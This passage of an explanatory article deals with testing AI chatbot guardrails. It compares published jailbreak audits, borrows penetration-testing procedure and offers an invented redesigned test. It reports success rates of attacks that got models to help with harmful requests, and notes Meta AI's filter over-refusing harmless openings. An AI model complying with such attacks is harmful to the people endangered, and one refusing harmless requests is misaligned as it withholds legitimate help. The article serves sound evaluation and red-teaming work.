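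The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* gives 8% to 88% as the success rate of attempts to get information about biological weapons. The figures apparently come from the same test of 15 models, but Conley and Chang give that range for all subjects together, including profanity, murder and extracting a model's hidden instructions. For most subjects, each model faced only five attacks. Five attacks can produce a rate of 80% or 100%, but not 88%, and are far too few to rank 15 models on biological weapons.

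### When rankings disagree

Claude did well and Gemini badly in both the Canadian audit and Cisco's test, although the researchers used different attackers and requests. That agreement is more persuasive than either ranking alone. The failure rates were less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 2% of runs through the developer interface in the Canadian audit and in 13.5% of Cisco's attacks. The Canadian figure is one failure in 60 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, so the gap probably reflects differences between the tests and not just luck.

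A much smaller experiment in *ADVERSA* (2026) found the reverse order. An AI model acting as the attacker succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and one of five with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exact 95% intervals are about 5% to 85% for Claude and 0.5% to 72% for Gemini, so the order could easily be due to chance. The attacker also refused to produce three of the ten possible attacks on Gemini, so Gemini faced fewer attacks.

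Gemini's result is still surprising. If each conversation had the 73% chance of success that Cisco measured for Gemini 3 Pro, one or no successes in five would happen only about 2% of the time. Google may have improved the model between versions, or this attacker may have been worse than Cisco's at getting past it, but five conversations can't distinguish these explanations.

Meta AI's results conflict even more. It helped in 97% of responses in the CCDH test but failed in only 5% of runs in the Canadian audit about six months later. Chance can't explain a difference that large. Meta may have strengthened its guardrails in the meantime. The two teams also used different requests and scoring rules, and the Canadian attacker began with harmless topics.

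Those harmless openings may have helped Meta AI's score. Its filter stopped 87% of the Canadian runs, and Steel and colleagues report that it was reacting to the harmless opening messages. Many of the attacks therefore ended before reaching the harmful requests. Such over-refusal can make a chatbot look very safe even though it might still help a person who states a violent purpose in some other way. To find out how much Meta AI had improved, someone would need to rerun the CCDH scenarios on the newer version and include some harmless questions.

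## How does informal probing differ from a controlled penetration test, and what can it borrow?

Repeating a published chatbot test is difficult if the first testers didn't record which accounts they used or when they gave up. Penetration testers avoid much of this trouble because they agree on these details with the system's owner before they start. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which NIST published for US government agencies, describes the standard procedure. Its list of tools is long out of date, but the procedure is much less so.

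Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers and the owner agree on goals and rules, and nobody tests the system yet. During discovery, the testers gather information and look for likely weaknesses. During the attack, they try to exploit those weaknesses, often returning to discovery with what they have learned. Reporting happens throughout and includes the written plan, the logs and the final report. Informal testers usually do discovery and attack together, and do much less planning and reporting.

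### Permission, scope and rules

The leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management both sign the rules of a penetration test. If the test involves another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. An informal tester has only the chatbot's terms of service, which may forbid the test.

Arranging a test with the system's owner affects the evidence as well as the tester's legal position. Penetration testers tell the owner which machines they will use, so that security staff can distinguish the test from a real attack. An AI company that doesn't know about a test sees only an account sending harmful requests, and may restrict that account. The tester could then wrongly conclude that the chatbot has become stricter for everyone.

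The scope lists the systems that testers may attack and those they must leave alone. For a chatbot, it needs to specify the product, the model, the type of account and settings such as web search, so "ChatGPT" alone would be too vague. Without these details, a tester may get a harmful answer through the developer interface and report it as what people see in the app, where the guardrails may differ.

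The rules of engagement for a penetration test cover working hours, permitted and forbidden actions, data handling, and what to do if something goes wrong. Suppose a company suspends an informal tester's account after 12 of 20 planned requests, and 6 of those 12 succeeded. The success rate is 50% if the tester drops the eight unsent requests and 30% if the tester counts them as blocked. Counting them as blocked gives the company credit for the suspension, while dropping them makes more sense if an attacker could easily open another account. A tester who hasn't chosen a method beforehand may be tempted to report the more dramatic figure.

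### The attacker and the level of access

Penetration testers imitate a particular attacker. To play an outsider, they receive little more than the network addresses of their targets and must find the rest from public sources. To play an insider, they receive the access and information that an employee would have. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers who plan to do both start with the outsider test, because testers who already know the system from the inside are no longer realistic outsiders.

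Informal testers often skip this step and conclude that "anyone" could do what they did. But a tester who has spent a week reading about a chatbot's filters can no longer stand in for a curious teenager. Someone who wants to test both kinds of attacker should play the novice before studying the filters, or use different people for the two roles.

A test can also be overt, meaning that the organisation's technical staff know about it, or covert. GAO's investigators tested covertly by posing as ordinary users. In a conventional covert test, upper management has given permission, which outsiders posing as customers usually lack. Covert testers normally exploit the most basic weaknesses they can find and don't check every defence. A successful covert test therefore shows that one route is open, but it is poor evidence of how many others are.

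### Coverage

Penetration testers rarely have time to test everything, so they may check a sample. Scarfone and colleagues note that scanning a few computers can be nearly as effective as scanning thousands, especially if the computers have similar configurations and the organisation manages them centrally.

Harmful requests don't meet that condition, because developers guard against some subjects much more heavily than others. If all 20 of a tester's requests are about fraud, the result applies only to fraud, even if the headline is broader.

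Feffer and colleagues found that even some professional testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A long list of successful attacks can therefore come from a single weakness. The simplest safeguard is to publish a list of the subjects nobody tested.

### Evidence and severity

Security teams often begin with a vulnerability scanner, a program that lists weaknesses a system might have. Scanners raise many false alarms, so penetration testers confirm a weakness by exploiting it. Like a scanner's output, a screenshot of an alarming chatbot answer shows only a possible weakness until someone has checked that the answer is harmful and correct.

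Checking one scanner's results with another is quick, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that the second tool can repeat the first one's mistakes. They consider manual checks slower but typically more accurate. The same probably applies to checking one AI judge with another, since two language models may misclassify the same answer in the same way.

A penetration tester's handwritten log gives at least the date and time, the tester's name, the machines involved, the tool, the command and any comments. Scarfone and colleagues prefer automatic recording because keeping a log by hand is slow and error-prone. A screen recording would serve the same purpose for a chatbot test and also preserve any notice that the company had switched models.

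A penetration test report rates the risk of each weakness. Rating that risk takes more work after a successful attack, because many attacks give the tester only part of the access a real intruder would want. For ordinary software, testers can consult a public database that scores known vulnerabilities on a common scale. AI companies have no agreed equivalent for guardrail failures, as Anthropic conceded during the dispute over Fable 5.

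Without severity ratings, a chatbot that produces ten crude insults looks worse than one that produces a single working weapon recipe. Testers can avoid this by defining a few severity levels in advance and counting the successful attacks at each level.

### The report and the retest

A penetration test report includes the method, results, an analysis of causes and a plan for repairs. For tests in which someone tries to trick employees into revealing information, Scarfone and colleagues also want a record of the tactics that failed. Such a record would be useful for chatbots too, because a developer who sees only the messages that got past the guardrails can't tell which defences worked.

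After the repairs, the testers return, and they can confirm a repair only by repeating the original test exactly. An easier option is to have the responsible staff sign a statement that they did the work, but then nobody has checked the result. All four companies offered this weaker kind of evidence when they said, after GAO's test, that their products had improved.

Such claims can be wrong. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, cites a 2023 NewsGuard test of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Five months after their developers had reportedly strengthened the safeguards, the chatbots produced false narratives at the same rate as before.

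One exact repeat is often enough for ordinary software, because the same attack on the same flaw tends to give the same result. For a chatbot it isn't. Suppose a message obtained a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the developer's repair did nothing. A single retest would still end in refusal 80% of the time. The tester would need 14 refusals in a row before the chance of such a run, with no real improvement, fell below 5%:

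0.8^14 ≈ 0.044

Even then, the tester would have shown only that this message works less often. To find out whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness, the tester would also need to try new wordings and related requests.

### How close professional AI red teams come

Professional AI red teams also often fall short of this standard. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, which tested Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and a mix of models at DEF CON. These systems are long out of date, and practice may have improved since.

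Some teams had a specific goal, such as investigating risks to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Two exercises ran for six or seven months before release, but crowdsourced testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Specific examples of harmful behaviour became public in only half the cases. All six exercises found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. The public record often didn't show whether the repairs worked.

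Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers and classified 69 as dealing only with harms that people may define or weigh differently, such as hate speech. For such harms, a red team can follow its procedure correctly and still not convince outsiders that it found a flaw. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". But they found that in every case red teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

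Several of the questions they list for planning an exercise would improve an informal test at no cost: what level of risk is acceptable, whether the testers' resources match the attacker's, and whether someone else could reconstruct the test.

Microsoft's red team works more like a penetration testing team. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel et al. describe each attack in terms of the system, the person the team imitates, the methods, the weakness and the impact. That person may be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The team starts with the harm it wants to prevent and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. This avoids some unnecessary tests. For example, a small model that can give only rudimentary information about weapons may not need weapons tests.

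Impact is the hardest part of this scheme to establish. In one case study, the team built a prototype that used a language model to run a telephone-style scam, and listed the impact as a user falling victim. The case study reports no trial on real people, so it shows that someone could build such a system, but not that it would deceive anyone.

Ofcom describes red teaming in four steps: assembling a team and setting objectives, attacking the model, analysing the results, and acting on them. Its experts said that some companies skip the last step because they are eager to launch. Ofcom also recommends that the team set a threshold before the test, above which it will call the model unsafe. Without a threshold, as in GAO's test, headline writers can decide what counts as failing.

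Ofcom estimates the work involved for an invented social media service that checks whether its new chatbot produces content promoting eating disorders:

| Stage | Person-days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Team, objectives and scenarios | 43 | 30% |
| Running the attacks | 55 | 38% |
| Analysis | 30 | 21% |
| Report | 15 | 10% |

Most informal testers can't spend 143 person-days on a test, but a similar division of time would suit a small test too. Ofcom estimates that the team spends well over half its time on work other than attacking the chatbot, while an informal tester may start typing prompts within minutes.

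The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers more of the responsibility. They should first state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom. They should then list the safeguards, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all of this is enough. The institute wants third parties to collect or assess some of the evidence.

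The first step would settle some arguments about informal tests. The institute suggests turning a rule for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The policy Google cited in response to GAO was only a rule for users. If the developer published this requirement, an outside tester could point to the sentence that an answer violated.

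The institute's advice is voluntary, and a developer could still set itself easy requirements. The AI Security Institute's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders can challenge each step of the argument if the developer publishes it.

### Where penetration testing is a poor model

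A penetration test, like informal probing, can't prove that a system is secure. Scarfone and colleagues call an assessment a snapshot of security at one point in time. Testers, unlike attackers, have a deadline and avoid methods that might cause damage. A clean report means only that these testers didn't get in with the time and methods they had.

Advance notice can also distort the results. Scarfone and colleagues warn that staff sometimes tighten a system's settings for the test and loosen them again afterwards. An outsider who tests a chatbot unannounced gets the product as customers use it, though the developer may still treat a suspicious account differently from a normal one.

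Outsiders also have more freedom to report bad news. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to launch the product. External teams are more likely to recommend blocking it but often lack the power to do so. Journalists can't block a release either, but they can publish what they find.

The biggest difference is in fixing the flaws that testing finds. After a penetration test, the owner can often install a missing update or correct a setting. No single line of code makes a language model answer a harmful request, because its behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but retraining may change other behaviour and a filter may block harmless requests. So the retest has to include requests the model handled properly before, as well as the ones it didn't.

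Penetration tests are expensive enough that Scarfone and colleagues think one a year may be sufficient, with cheaper and more frequent checks in between. A company may change its chatbot many times a year, and a small test could serve as the cheaper check if someone repeats it unchanged every month.

### The same 80 attempts, redesigned

The tester in the invented log made 80 attempts on 20 harmful requests and adapted the wording after each refusal. The same number of attempts can support stronger claims with a different plan:

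20 requests × 2 wordings × 2 fresh sessions = 80 attempts

Fifteen of the requests are harmful, and five are harmless look-alikes. The tester writes both wordings of each request in advance and has a second person confirm that they mean the same thing. The tester starts a new conversation for every attempt, with memory switched off if possible, and sends the messages in random order. Every request gets all four attempts, because fixing the number of attempts keeps retries from skewing the count in one direction.

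Before starting, the tester also writes down the product and account, the kind of attacker, the scoring rule, the severity levels, and what happens if the company suspends the account. The random order also means that a suspension halfway through won't remove every test of one subject. Two raters then score the answers without knowing the wording or session, so their expectations can't influence the result. The log contains every message and reply, including refusals.

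Suppose the 15 harmful requests produce the following invented results:

| Harmful requests | Successes with first wording | Successes with second wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 9 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The tester can report that 6 of the 15 requests, or 40%, succeeded at least once in four attempts, and two succeeded all four times. The 95% confidence interval for the 40% is about 16% to 68%, if the 15 requests are representative of the others the tester has in mind.

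The results also help to separate luck from wording, which wasn't possible with the original log. Sending the same message in a second session changed the outcome for only 2 of the 30 harmful messages, so this chatbot was fairly consistent. The second wording did better on four requests and worse on none. If the two wordings were equally good, all four differences would favour the same one about one time in eight. This hints that wording mattered, so it is worth testing on new requests.

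Five harmless requests are enough to expose a chatbot that refuses everything on a subject. If it refuses all five, its over-refusal rate for such requests is probably above 55%. If it answers all five, the rate could still be as high as 45%, so five requests can't show that over-refusal is rare.

Including the harmless look-alikes leaves fewer harmful requests in the test, which makes the estimate less precise. If the chatbot refused every attempt on 15 harmful requests, the upper limit on the share that succeed within four attempts would be 18.1%, compared with 13.9% for 20 requests. The trade-off seems worthwhile, because without the look-alikes a perfect score might mean only that the chatbot refuses everything.

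### What the fixed test misses

The new design searches much less deeply. In the earlier example, where two more requests succeeded at each of five rewordings, a tester limited to two wordings would have found only 6 of the 14 successes. The fixed test also doesn't let the tester follow up on an interesting answer. GAO's investigators got their results only through follow-up questions, so a fixed test like this one might have found no problems with any of the four chatbots.

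Free exploration is therefore still useful, as a separate phase with its own log and time limit. After the fixed test, the tester might spend four hours trying anything within the rules, particularly on the nine requests that never succeeded. The tester should report any verified success along with the hours it took, but shouldn't add it to the 6 of 15, because those six requests succeeded under a different procedure.

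The tester can also explore first to find promising wordings, but should do so with different requests from those in the fixed test. Otherwise, the test would reuse the requests that made a wording look good.

Bullwinkel et al. make a similar distinction at a much larger scale. A benchmark measures harms that people already know about, while a red team can look for new ones. The 80 attempts are in effect a tiny benchmark, and the four hours are red teaming. If the tester finds a new kind of failure while exploring, they can add it to the next fixed test to measure how common it is.

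### Reporting to the developer and the public

Penetration testers report a critical weakness immediately to a contact named in the plan, rather than waiting for the final report. An informal tester has no such contact and should find out, before the test begins, where the developer accepts reports. The private report should include the complete conversations, the time and account, and how many times each message failed, so the developer can reproduce the problem. Anthropic asked GAO for this kind of detail.

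The full log needs protection because it contains working prompts and harmful answers. Scarfone and colleagues recommend encrypting such material, limiting who can see it, and deciding in advance when to delete it. A shared online spreadsheet is a bad place for the log, even though it is the obvious tool for a small team.

The public report can leave out the working prompts and still let readers judge the test. It can give the subject of each request, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, the result of every attempt, and the time spent exploring. It can also include the harmless look-alikes and the model's answers to them in full. Feffer and colleagues also want red teams to disclose their costs and the important risks they knowingly didn't test, neither of which would help an attacker much.

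Readers still have to trust the tester about the withheld parts. An independent expert could read the full log and confirm the scoring. The tester could also publish a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered it. The hash couldn't reveal attempts that the tester never recorded.

### Legal protection for testers

Outsiders take a risk when they test a chatbot, even in good faith. According to Ofcom, some developers prohibit external red teaming, and testers may lose their accounts or even face legal action. Ofcom says this is one reason tests by journalists and civil society groups have tended to be small, or to cover only open models and a narrow range of harms.

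Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but those companies then decide who may test them. Ofcom cites Longpre and colleagues, who found that such programmes sometimes favoured researchers who shared the company's values. A company that chooses its own testers may get a flattering record even if each test is conducted honestly.

Bug bounties are another authorised way to test guardrails. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, worked with HackerOne to pay outside hackers for each weakness they found in its image tools and chatbot. Snap gave them about a hundred descriptions of images that its rules prohibited, so both sides knew the scope. One of Snap's safety staff was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI and succeeded through creativity and persistence. But because a bounty pays only for successes, its records are a poor basis for estimating how often guardrails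 fail unless the hackers also log their failed attempts.

A safe harbour would protect more people. This is a company's public promise not to ban or sue testers who act in good faith and follow stated rules, such as reporting privately first and not harming other users. To be useful for measurement, it would also have to cover repeated attempts, since a test that stops at the first flagged message can't measure how often the guardrails fail.

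Such a promise binds only the company that makes it. If one company's app runs on another company's model, the tester may need permission from both, just as a penetration tester needs consent from the owner of an outside network. A company also cannot waive the criminal law. In the UK it is an offence to make or possess child sexual abuse material, so a tester who tried to get a chatbot to produce it could still be prosecuted.
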